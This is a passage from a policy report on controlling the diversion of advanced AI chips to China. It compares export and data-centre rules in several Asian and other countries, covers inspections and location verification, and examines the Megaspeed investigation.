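Taiwan sits one step earlier in the supply chain. Its factories build many of the servers that other companies sell.

Article 13 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities". The list largely follows the EU's, so its APP test probably covers H100 servers. The exporter must declare the end use and end user, and nobody may change either without permission. The Act also requires permission for transit, transshipment and storage in a bonded warehouse or free-trade zone when specified goods are bound for restricted places, including China.

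These powers are more complete than Thailand's and have been in place for much longer. However, the penalties depend on the destination. Exporting listed goods to a restricted place without a permit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, while exporting them without a permit to an unrestricted place generally leads to an administrative penalty. Taiwanese officials would therefore treat a server declared for Malaysia as a fairly ordinary case unless they discovered that it would be shipped onward.

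Taiwan has also used its law against particular chip buyers. In June 2025 its trade authority added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of entities that exporters need approval to supply with controlled goods. Eight months earlier, the research firm TechInsights had found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after finding that a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

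The Sophgo affair shows the limits of a blacklist. TSMC would have refused an order from Huawei, which had been under American restrictions for years, but the order came from another company. Taiwan's listing of Huawei does make the law clearer for Taiwanese exporters, who now have to refuse Huawei under Taiwanese as well as American rules. Such a listing is politically easier in Taiwan than in Singapore or Malaysia, because Taiwan has its own reasons to keep advanced chips from China, which it regards as a military threat.

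Officials have to find suspicious orders within a very large lawful trade. NVIDIA says that most of the data-centre revenue it lists under Taiwan comes from American and European end customers, so most permits would probably concern harmless shipments. Officials could reasonably scrutinise new buyers in Southeast Asia more closely than the large American cloud companies, provided the application names the real buyer.

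### Vietnam's decree of 2025

Vietnam moved from scattered rules to a general system of strategic trade control on 10 October 2025, when the government issued Decree 259/2025/ND-CP, effective the same day. The decree covers exports, re-exports, transit and transshipment of goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and makes the Ministry of Industry and Trade the main licensing authority. It also places duties on exporters who know or suspect that unlisted goods are for such weapons.

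On paper, Vietnam regulates transit more fully than Thailand. The decree's effect on AI chips depends on the detailed lists that ministries issue under it, and it is unclear whether any list in force covers them. If officials adopt the EU's categories, Vietnam's controls will use the APP test and will not cover the newest servers. If officials rely on suspicion instead, they will have the same problem as Malaysia with chips that have no connection to weapons of mass destruction.

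Vietnam has a particular reason to build a system that Washington trusts, because it wants to leave Country Group D:1, the US national-security list. It was in that group when BIS wrote its 2023 chip rule, so exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips there three years before they needed one for Malaysia. That is presumably also why BIS did not name Vietnam in November 2026, although American lawmakers had included it in their March request to suspend licences. Vietnam's government said in February 2026 that President Trump had promised to have the country removed from the restricted lists, but nothing changes for exporters until BIS amends its regulations.

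Enforcement will be harder than in a country with little electronics trade. Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US’ Heightened Export Controls?* gives Vietnam's exports of integrated circuits and parts to China as about $6.8 billion, compared with about $43 million for Indonesia in 2023. A $50 million consignment of smuggled chips would more than double the Indonesian figure but add less than 1% to the Vietnamese one. (Servers usually travel under a different customs code, so the comparison applies to chips shipped separately.)

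### Emirati law and the assurances to Washington

In 2021, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) replaced its 2007 export control law with Federal Decree-Law No. 43 on goods subject to non-proliferation. The law covers exports, re-exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, and it applies in the free zones, through which much of Dubai's trade passes. The Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation issues the permits, and applicants must identify the end user. The control list appears to follow the international ones, so the UAE probably treats AI servers much as Taiwan does.

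For large AI projects, however, the commitments that the UAE and its companies have made to the United States matter more. The UAE was in Country Group D:4, the missile-technology group, so advanced chips have needed an American licence since 2023, which gave Washington bargaining power. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group that buys many of the chips, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Microsoft said the deal came with a binding assurance agreement negotiated with both governments.

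In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI partnership and a data-centre campus planned to reach five gigawatts, and the White House said the UAE would align its national-security regulations more closely with American ones and protect American technology against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

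Unlike a permit rule, these assurances do not depend on winning a criminal case. If G42 broke them, the United States could refuse the next licence, which would be a serious loss for a company planning to buy chips for years. The assurances also cover chips after they arrive, which Malaysia's directive does not.

Undertakings such as G42's bind only the companies and projects that are party to them. A small trader in a Dubai free zone who obtained 50 servers from another country would be subject to Emirati law and American export rules but not to those undertakings. Neither the Emirati nor the American government appears to have published the full terms, so outsiders can't tell how far Emirati regulations have changed. The May 2025 commitment is only political unless the UAE puts it into law.

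### Indonesia's missing general law

Indonesia still appears to have no general law on strategic trade. It controls nuclear and chemical materials under separate laws, and its customs service supervises goods in transit like any other goods. An exporter of AI servers must file an ordinary customs declaration, but has no list of dual-use goods to check and no general duty to name the end user. If the declaration is truthful, sending H100s from Jakarta to Shenzhen probably breaks American law but no Indonesian export control.

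Indonesia's government does not seem to have given a specific reason for leaving AI chips uncontrolled. The closest thing to a reason is the position of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose disarmament work Indonesia coordinates. The movement has long objected to what it calls undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. From that point of view, rich suppliers impose export controls on others, and Jakarta has little incentive to adopt them voluntarily.

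Fulcrum, however, says that a national law would give companies trading in sensitive technologies legal certainty about what they can export. At present, an Indonesian company has to work out American law itself, with no local authority to ask for a ruling.

Indonesia may be able to require permits for AI servers without a new act. Its 2014 Trade Law allows the government to restrict trade in goods to protect national security, so ministers could in principle impose the requirement by regulation. In a July 2025 joint statement on a trade agreement, Indonesia and the United States said they would cooperate on export controls, but the statement did not create a permit requirement.

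A border check would also have missed the best-known Indonesian case. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, to be used by INF Tech, a Shanghai company. The arrangement was apparently lawful at the time, and INF Tech could use the chips while they stayed in Indonesia. The case may be part of the reason BIS named Indonesia, but BIS hasn't said so.

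### Brazil after the American rule

Brazil's Law No. 9,112 of 1995 requires federal authorisation to export "sensitive goods", which include dual-use goods and goods for nuclear, chemical and biological purposes. An interministerial commission oversees the system. Brazil belongs to the international groups that control nuclear and missile technology but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which created the shared computer entry. Brazil's control lists therefore probably don't cover AI servers.

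Brazil is the only Latin American country that BIS named (Lucas, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*, 2026). The day after the rule became public, President Lula's government was still assessing its effects (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). The government does not appear to have proposed a chip control of its own. Brazil is far from the usual smuggling routes, so it could fairly ask for evidence of diversion before building a system to stop it.

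The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) offers construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, as a different explanation for the listing. TikTok, owned by China's ByteDance, plans a large data centre there. If that is the reason, Washington is more worried about who will use chips in Brazil than about anyone shipping them out, and a Brazilian export permit would do little to reassure it.

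The American controls on Chinese buyers and on large rentals to them apply worldwide, but the rental control exempts recommender systems, and TikTok's main business is recommending videos. Without Brazil's listing, a Brazilian company might have been able to buy thousands of chips and rent them to TikTok for that purpose without a licence. Now it has to apply for one before the chips arrive. BIS has not confirmed that it listed Brazil because of the Pecém project, but the project would explain the listing better than Brazil's record on smuggling does.

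The listing also affects buyers with no Chinese connection. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, expects it to affect private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through a tax scheme called Redata, and a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy. If the supercomputer uses advanced American chips and its supplier doesn't qualify for an exception, the government will need US approval for it.

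## Checks after delivery: who uses the chips and where they are

A border permit records what an exporter declares on the day a shipment leaves. Suppose the supplier of the 100 servers for Johor gets every licence it needs and fills in every form truthfully, but two years later the cloud company runs short of money and sells 20 of the servers. If the new owner sends them abroad as "computer components", customs officers will discover what they are only by opening the crates. A sale to another Malaysian company would not go through customs at all.

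The other 80 servers might stay where they are while a company in Shenzhen rents them. In that case only data crosses the border. A finished AI model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data and had used about 300 servers with NVIDIA chips there. A permit officer at the airport would have had nothing to check when they arrived or left. At eight H100-class chips each, the servers would hold about 2,400 chips, with a combined TPP roughly three times the 12 million above which BIS now requires a licence.

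Detecting either of these requires questioning the data centre's operator, inspecting the machines or getting the chips to report their location.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The government has no register of tenants to check that estimate against.

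In November 2026 the Malaysian government was considering a law that would make data centres disclose their operator, their location and the number of AI processors they hold. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, which cites the newspaper Malay Mail, the law would also require reports of AI chip imports and electricity consumption. Operators would have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use.

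Such a law would give Malaysia the import record it lacks, and inspectors would know how many chips to expect at each site. It would not show who was using the chips unless it also required operators to name their tenants, and the reported list of requirements does not include that. For the 80 rented servers in Johor, an operator could truthfully report its own name, its address and 640 chips without mentioning any connection to Shenzhen.

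It is also unclear when the law might pass. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill should reach the cabinet in 2027. The economy ministry said the bill responds to concerns about energy, water and local economic benefits, and did not mention chips. The disclosure duty could go in that bill or a separate one.

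A late start would matter less than it seems, because Malaysia has not yet built most of its planned capacity. Only 55 of its 117 approved projects were operating in November, according to Tan's *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The 117 would need up to 23,500 megawatts, as Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reported, or about 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts in Teoh's estimate. A law passed in 2027 could therefore cover most of the chips from the day they arrive. (Some of the projects may never be built. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen" because of the new American rules.)

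### Electricity as evidence

Reporting electricity use is meant to reveal missing servers, since AI servers need a lot of power. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. Excluding cooling, the 100 servers in Johor would draw up to 1,020 kilowatts, and removing 20 of them would lower that maximum to 816.

But servers do not always run at full power. A hundred servers averaging 60% of full power use as much electricity as 80 servers at 75%, so the missing 20 could look like an ordinary change in workload. Tom's Hardware raises the problems of variable power use and a lack of physical audits. A dishonest operator could also hide the gap in power use by running old machines that do no useful work.

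Meter readings are much better for detecting a purchase far too large for the buyer. The roughly 8,300 servers that "Company-1" may have bought from Supermicro would need about 85 megawatts before cooling. If Company-1 was OBON, its small data centre in Bangkok could have run only a fraction of them, and officials could have worked this out from its electricity connection without visiting the site.

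### What Malaysia told its data centres in November 2026

Malaysia has relied on advice. On 18 November, the day before the American rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Reuters that data centres should comply with it. The headline of AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) uses "must" instead of "should", but the minister does not seem to have issued a legal order or cited any Malaysian law. Malaysiakini reports him as saying that operators who want American chips must follow American regulations, which they would have to do regardless of Malaysia's position.

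At the same time, Johari was asking Washington what the rule meant, particularly for licensing and for data-centre services to third parties. Operators therefore had to follow requirements that their own government was still trying to clarify. An operator that ignored the minister would risk losing its supply of American chips, but it is hard to see what Malaysian penalty it would face.

More specific advice followed on 24 November, after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. MITI asked the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), which promotes and approves investment, to notify every data centre of the listing and advise against hosting the seven companies, leasing them space or providing them with services. This advice is in one respect broader than the American listing, which restricts the supply of American goods and technology but does not by itself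 forbid leasing space to the companies.

Even identifying the companies was difficult. BIS listed three of them under Malaysia, but MITI said that one, PT Megaspeed International, was neither a Malaysian company nor a data-centre tenant there. According to Tan, it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

Following the advice may also lead to the relocation of chips that Washington wants to track, because a tenant that has to leave a data centre will want to take its servers with it. MITI could ask operators to report serial numbers and the servers' destination before a listed tenant leaves, but it does not appear to have done so.

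### Singapore's licences for data centres

Singapore has gone further than Malaysia in licensing data centres, though for different reasons. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 with the support of all MPs (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The bill creates two licences, which the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), will issue.

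| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational digital infrastructure | Data centres that serve outside customers and can supply at least 10 megawatts to computing equipment; cloud providers that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore | Protect the service from attacks and failures, plan for recovery, report incidents |
| Data centre | Data centres that can supply at least 3 megawatts to computing equipment | Meet energy-efficiency standards, and perhaps water standards later |

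None of these duties concerns who uses the chips. The *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), lists the aims as security, resilience and sustainability. For example, the government wants a bank's payment system to survive a fire. A data centre can meet that standard while renting all its chips to a company in Shenzhen.

The ministry also said that the requirements would apply only to what an operator directly controls. In co-location data centres, where customers rent space and install their own machines, the requirements would not cover those machines, which are the servers most relevant to diversion.

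Licence holders must report ownership changes of 5% or more, and the ministry wants "greater visibility" of who owns data centres. Such reports would help reveal an operator's Chinese parent company, but not its tenants.

The size thresholds are also poorly suited to controlling chips. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 95 H100 servers, which need just under 1 megawatt. A data centre in Singapore could hold about three times that much computing power without needing either licence. The revenue test for cloud providers is even less suitable, because it counts only income from users in Singapore. A cloud company whose customers were all in China could earn billions without meeting the test.

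IMDA could still adapt the system. It can set and change licence conditions, issue codes of practice and send officers to investigate, and it can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. The detailed rules were still being drafted in October. IMDA might be able to require operators to keep a record of their large tenants as a licence condition without a new act, although a court could ask whether that condition served the current act's purposes.

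Singapore's shortage of land and power gives the government another way to find out who uses the chips. Operators compete for new capacity, and commitments they make in their bids can become licence conditions. The government could favour bidders that promise to identify their customers. Several MPs asked whether even the present requirements might push investment to neighbouring countries, and they would presumably object more strongly to asking operators about their customers.

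### Conditions set by NVIDIA and by lenders

Chip suppliers can ask customers for information that governments do not request. According to Teoh, NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to provide some know-your-customer information and to limit their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. NVIDIA does not appear to have published the cap or explained how it measures "services", which could mean revenue, chips or hours of use.

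A contract like this works in any country without a new law, and NVIDIA can enforce it by refusing the next order. But NVIDIA earns money from the orders it would have to refuse. It also has contracts mainly with its partners, so a company that buys servers from a distributor may never have agreed to a cap.

The 49% limit is also a different kind of limit from the American one, since it is a share and BIS's is an amount. Suppose it applies to the number of chips:

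| Data centre | Chips rented to Chinese customers | NVIDIA's cap | BIS's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4,900, or about 78 million TPP | Within it | More than six times over it |
| 700 H100s | 700, or about 11 million TPP | Far over it | Below it |

A partner that has kept to NVIDIA's cap for years may therefore have needed an American licence since 19 November. NVIDIA may have designed the cap to keep partners from depending mainly on Chinese customers, but it does little to limit how much computing power any one of those customers can rent.

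The cap also depends on partners knowing who their customers are. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, is an NVIDIA partner. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. If that is right, a partner that asked only for its tenant's name would have learned of a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent, but not of Alibaba.

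Lenders have also begun to ask questions. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months until Washington's position was clear. One said no lender would deal with a company once the United States began investigating it. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects without a clear way to comply with American rules might have trouble raising money.

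Banks can put real pressure on borrowers before anyone installs a chip. But they are protecting their loans, so they will care most about borrowers whom the US government is likely to notice. They also have no such influence over a smuggler who can pay for 50 servers in advance without a loan.

### Counting the servers

The most direct check is to inspect the data centre. A government can do this on its own territory if its law allows, a supplier can if its contract allows, and American officials can with the host government's consent. MITI has not said whether its officers count chips on their routine visits to Malaysian data centres.

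A count is useful only if the inspector checks it against a list that the operator did not write. Before a visit to Johor, the inspector would get the serial numbers of the 100 servers and their 800 chips from the server maker. The inspector would then choose servers from that list, find them in the building, and read the serial numbers both electronically from the running chips and from the labels on the outside.

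Labels alone are weak evidence. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that people used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Non-working replicas like those in that case would fail an electronic test, because each H100 contains a secret cryptographic key from the factory. An inspector can send the chip a random number and check that the signed reply matches NVIDIA's records.

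The inspector does not need to test every server. If 20 of the 100 servers are missing and the inspector picks 10 from the list at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them is missing. If only two of the 100 are missing, the chance falls to 19%. Random checks therefore detect large diversions more reliably than small ones, which is a reasonable trade-off when one visit has to cover thousands of chips.

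The operator must not choose the sample and should have little warning. Otherwise, a company with two sites could show inspectors the same servers at both. Inspectors also need repair records, because chips fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. If a serial number is missing, the chip may have gone back to the factory, and the manufacturer can confirm whether it arrived.

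The main constraint on American inspections is staff. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia. BIS has sought more money for enforcement since then, so the number may have risen. One officer visiting one data centre a week would need more than a year to cover the 55 operating in Malaysia alone.

Host governments have more people and do not need anyone's permission to check, but they may lack a reason to. Johari said in November that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules, and that anyone who alleged it should supply names and shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, as AsiaOne reported. That is fair to the companies, but counting the chips would not accuse anyone, and it would produce some of the evidence the minister is waiting for.

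### Working out a chip's location from network delay

An inspection shows where a server is only on the day of the visit. Engineers have proposed checking far more often by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. Satellite positioning is less suitable because AI chips do not contain receivers, satellite signals are weak inside buildings, and cheap equipment can fake them. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined the timing method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024).

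A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature to establish which chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is:

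distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal takes one millisecond to travel from a landmark to a chip and back, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it, so it could be in Johor but not in China.

It is hard to make a chip seem closer than it is, because a signal from Shenzhen cannot arrive sooner than light allows. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that makes the chip seem farther away. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometres of distance per millisecond of round-trip time. The table gives the shortest possible round trip from Singapore by fibre and by radio.

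| Location of the chip | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre park in Johor | 50 km | 0.5 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Sanya, on China's Hainan island | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Beijing | 4,480 km | 45 ms | 30 ms |

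Real connections are slower than this because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign the number. If these together add five milliseconds, the verifier can tell only that a chip next door to the landmark is within 500 kilometres of it, or 750 on the cautious assumption. That is still good enough for Johor, because all of mainland China is much farther away.

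The method is less useful near China's border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to confirm that a chip was in Vietnam, or within one millisecond on the cautious assumption. More landmarks help, since the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each. But the method cannot reliably distinguish Johor from Singapore, so it would not detect a transfer between the two, or a move of the 20 servers to another building in Johor.

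Location checks have two other weaknesses, both unrelated to distance. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a device in Johor and have that device respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. That would take considerable skill, and a separate effort for each chip if every chip has its own key. Disconnecting the chip so that it doesn't respond is much simpler. The lack of a response would alert the verifier, but chips also stop responding when they break, lose power or run on a network that the owner has deliberately isolated, so someone would have to visit to find out the reason. Location checks would help a small number of inspectors decide where to go, which may be their greatest value.

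The delay also cannot show who is using the chip. A server in Johor responds to a location check just as quickly whether its customer is in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur.

### American bills and NVIDIA's software

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate and House in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized location or tampered with. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

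The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location features to keep chips out of countries of concern. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American investigators had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted. This method is simpler and can follow individual suspicious shipments, but it is not practical for monitoring hundreds of thousands of chips.

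NVIDIA announced monitoring software for data centres in December 2025. Reuters reported that it could estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, and that NVIDIA would offer it first for its Blackwell chips, which include the B200. This suggests that basic location checks need no new hardware. The software is optional and customers install it themselves, so a smuggler would leave it off, though an honest operator could use it to reassure a bank or a regulator. It would become a control only if a licence, a contract or a host country's law required it.

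### Privacy, security and sovereignty

A duty to name tenants would break some of the confidentiality promises that cloud companies have made to their customers. Competitors could also learn a good deal about a company's plans from a list of tenants and chip counts. Governments could reduce these problems by asking only about large customers and keeping the answers confidential, as they do with bank records. Location checks are less intrusive because the landmark needs the chip's identity and a time measurement, but not the customer's data.

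In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches and backdoors into chips because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. This is a strong argument against kill switches, since an attacker with one stolen password could shut down hospitals and power companies, but a weaker one against a check that can only make a chip sign a number. Even so, attackers can probe any software that answers messages from outside, and some operators keep their AI servers off the internet for that reason. Those operators could run a landmark inside their own network if an outsider could verify its location.

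China has also treated location tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese distrust matters little to the United States for chips that China may not buy, but BIS now considers licences to sell H200s there. Customers elsewhere might also prefer a chip that does not send data to an American company.

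For a hub's government, the harder question is who receives the location data. If NVIDIA or BIS ran all the landmarks, Americans would know the location of every advanced chip in Malaysia, including those its government and armed forces use. Singapore has said it does not enforce American export controls, so it might find it difficult to explain a permanent American monitoring system on its territory.

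A host government could instead run the landmarks itself and tell the United States only about chips that failed the test. That would protect its secrets, but the United States would have to trust a government it may suspect of tolerating diversion. Sharing the signed replies would help, because NVIDIA could confirm that they came from real chips. But the signatures do not prove that the time measurements are accurate, so American officials would still want to test the landmarks occasionally.

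## How differences between national rules weaken enforcement

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, runs NVIDIA chips in Malaysian data centres through its subsidiary Speedmatrix, reportedly for Alibaba. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia have all looked into whether some of the company's chips went on to China. None of them appears to have charged Megaspeed by early December 2026, and none has said publicly where all the chips are.

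### Three governments and one company

Megaspeed seems to have started buying chips with Alibaba's money. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites corporate and customs records that Bloomberg obtained. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was to rent computing power to Alibaba. On 18 June 2024 Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, with shares in Speedmatrix as collateral, and Megaspeed began importing NVIDIA chips within a week. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 1,580 servers. The rental itself was probably lawful at the time, but that does not settle whether some of the chips were physically moved to China.

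The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments have not said how many chips the agents found.

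Singapore's police and customs service had started their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June, the day of the joint visit. The two governments had therefore been investigating the same company for about four months without Singapore knowing.

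The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market. Police needed records from the countries at both ends of the route to find out whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the declarations. In February 2026 they concluded they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

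Malaysia had the best access to the servers. Its home minister told reporters that police had opened an inquiry in April 2025 into American allegations that smugglers were using the country as a transit point (AsiaOne, *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?*, 2026). But nineteen months after the inquiry opened, the trade minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that Speedmatrix, a data-centre tenant, imports its own servers. Malaysian officials could have counted the servers at any time, but they had no import register to compare the count with.

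On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to its Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. BIS needs far less evidence to list a company than a prosecutor needs in court, which helps explain why the United States could act while Singapore could not.

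Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the American inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that matched each chip to NVIDIA's serial numbers would establish more than the three governments have so far, but Megaspeed does not appear to have published one. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

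### Where the rules do not meet

The case involves most of the kinds of gaps that can arise between countries' rules. Some let a smuggler choose an easier route, while others would exist even if every hub had the same law.

| Gap | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Item lists | Malaysia's chip thresholds cover a B300 server; the older computer test in Taiwan's list probably does not | The same server needs a permit on one route but not on another |
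| Triggers | Malaysia asks what the exporter suspects, Singapore whether someone lied, the United States who owns the buyer | A truthful sale can break American law and no hub's law |
| Transit | Malaysia requires permits for transit; Thailand's licensing scheme leaves it out | A trader can describe an export as goods passing through |
| Remote use | The United States has regulated large rentals since November 2026; no hub appears to | Chinese customers use chips that never move |
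| Evidence sharing | Singapore needs records from American suppliers and Malaysian customs | An investigation stalls although the records exist |
| Penalties | A Malaysian company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit; a Thai offender who ignores an order to stop a shipment faces one of about $6,000 | The same act carries very different risks |

Differences in what triggers each country's rules matter most when investigators examine past shipments, because governments might agree on what happened and still disagree on whether anyone committed a crime. Suppose Speedmatrix had sent 100 servers to Shenzhen in December 2024. The export would have needed an American licence. In Malaysia, where the permit rule was still seven months away, it would probably have been legal unless someone lied to customs. Singapore could have prosecuted if the company had declared that the servers would stay in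 Malaysia, but not if it had declared China as their destination.

Transit also splits up the evidence. When a trader ships servers from Taiwan through Kuala Lumpur to China, the Taiwanese declaration can list Malaysia as the destination while the Malaysian papers list China. Each document looks acceptable by itself. The lie is visible only when the two are compared, and no official is routinely assigned to compare them. The senders of the 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026 seem to have tried a version of this. According to The Straits Times, the airport's customs director said they had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions.

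Remote use is different because a smuggler gains nothing by choosing one hub over another, since Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all lack a rule on who may rent chips. Making their present laws identical would therefore not affect Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed. The gap is between the hubs' rules and American rules, which can now require an operator in Johor to get a licence for a tenant that Malaysian law does not require it to name.

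Differences between national laws make it harder for countries to share evidence, which would be a problem even if their laws were the same. Many governments will use compulsory powers for a foreign investigation only if the conduct would also be a crime at home, a condition called dual criminality. If a chip is on the American control list but not on Singapore's, a breach of American export law alone may not meet this condition, and American investigators would also need to show fraud or a false declaration.

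Requests for information can also go unanswered. Singapore says it asked the United States and "other destination jurisdictions" for information. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that his country had received no formal request about Megaspeed from either Singapore or the United States, as Teoh reported. Both accounts could be true if the Singaporean police asked informally or asked about other companies in the same investigation. A ministry that waits for a formal request may do nothing while another country's police expect an answer.

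Relations between Singapore and Washington have since improved a little. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, visited Washington on 12 and 13 November, and the two sides agreed at a senior-level meeting to keep discussing the matter, according to Garekar's *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026). Teo later said that they would keep communicating about the continuing investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). Neither side has announced that Singapore has received the records it wanted from Supermicro.

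Differences in penalties probably affect a smuggler's choice of route less than differences in detection. If customs stops one in five shipments worth 50 million ringgit each, about the size of each airport seizure in Malaysia, the smuggler loses on average 20% of the value of each shipment through confiscation. If every seizure also led to the maximum Malaysian corporate fine, 40% of the shipment's value, the average loss would rise by 8 percentage points. A fine as small as Thailand's would add almost nothing. But if customs stopped three shipments in five, the smuggler would lose 60% through confiscation alone. Prison could matter more than these losses to people whom the police can arrest, though the six people in the Megaspeed inquiry show how easily suspects can stay away.

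### An illustration of route switching

What a hub achieves by becoming stricter on its own depends on whether smugglers move elsewhere. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Three hubs each handle 1,000 diverted chips a year and stop 20% of them, so together they stop 600 and 2,400 get through. Hub A then raises its rate to 60%. If a share *m* of its traffic moves to the other two hubs, the number of chips stopped is:

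stopped = 600 × (1 − m) + 0.2 × (2,000 + 1,000 × m) = 1,000 − 400 × m

| Scenario | Chips stopped | Chips that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All three hubs stop 20% | 600 | 2,400 |
| Hub A stops 60%; its traffic stays | 1,000 | 2,000 |
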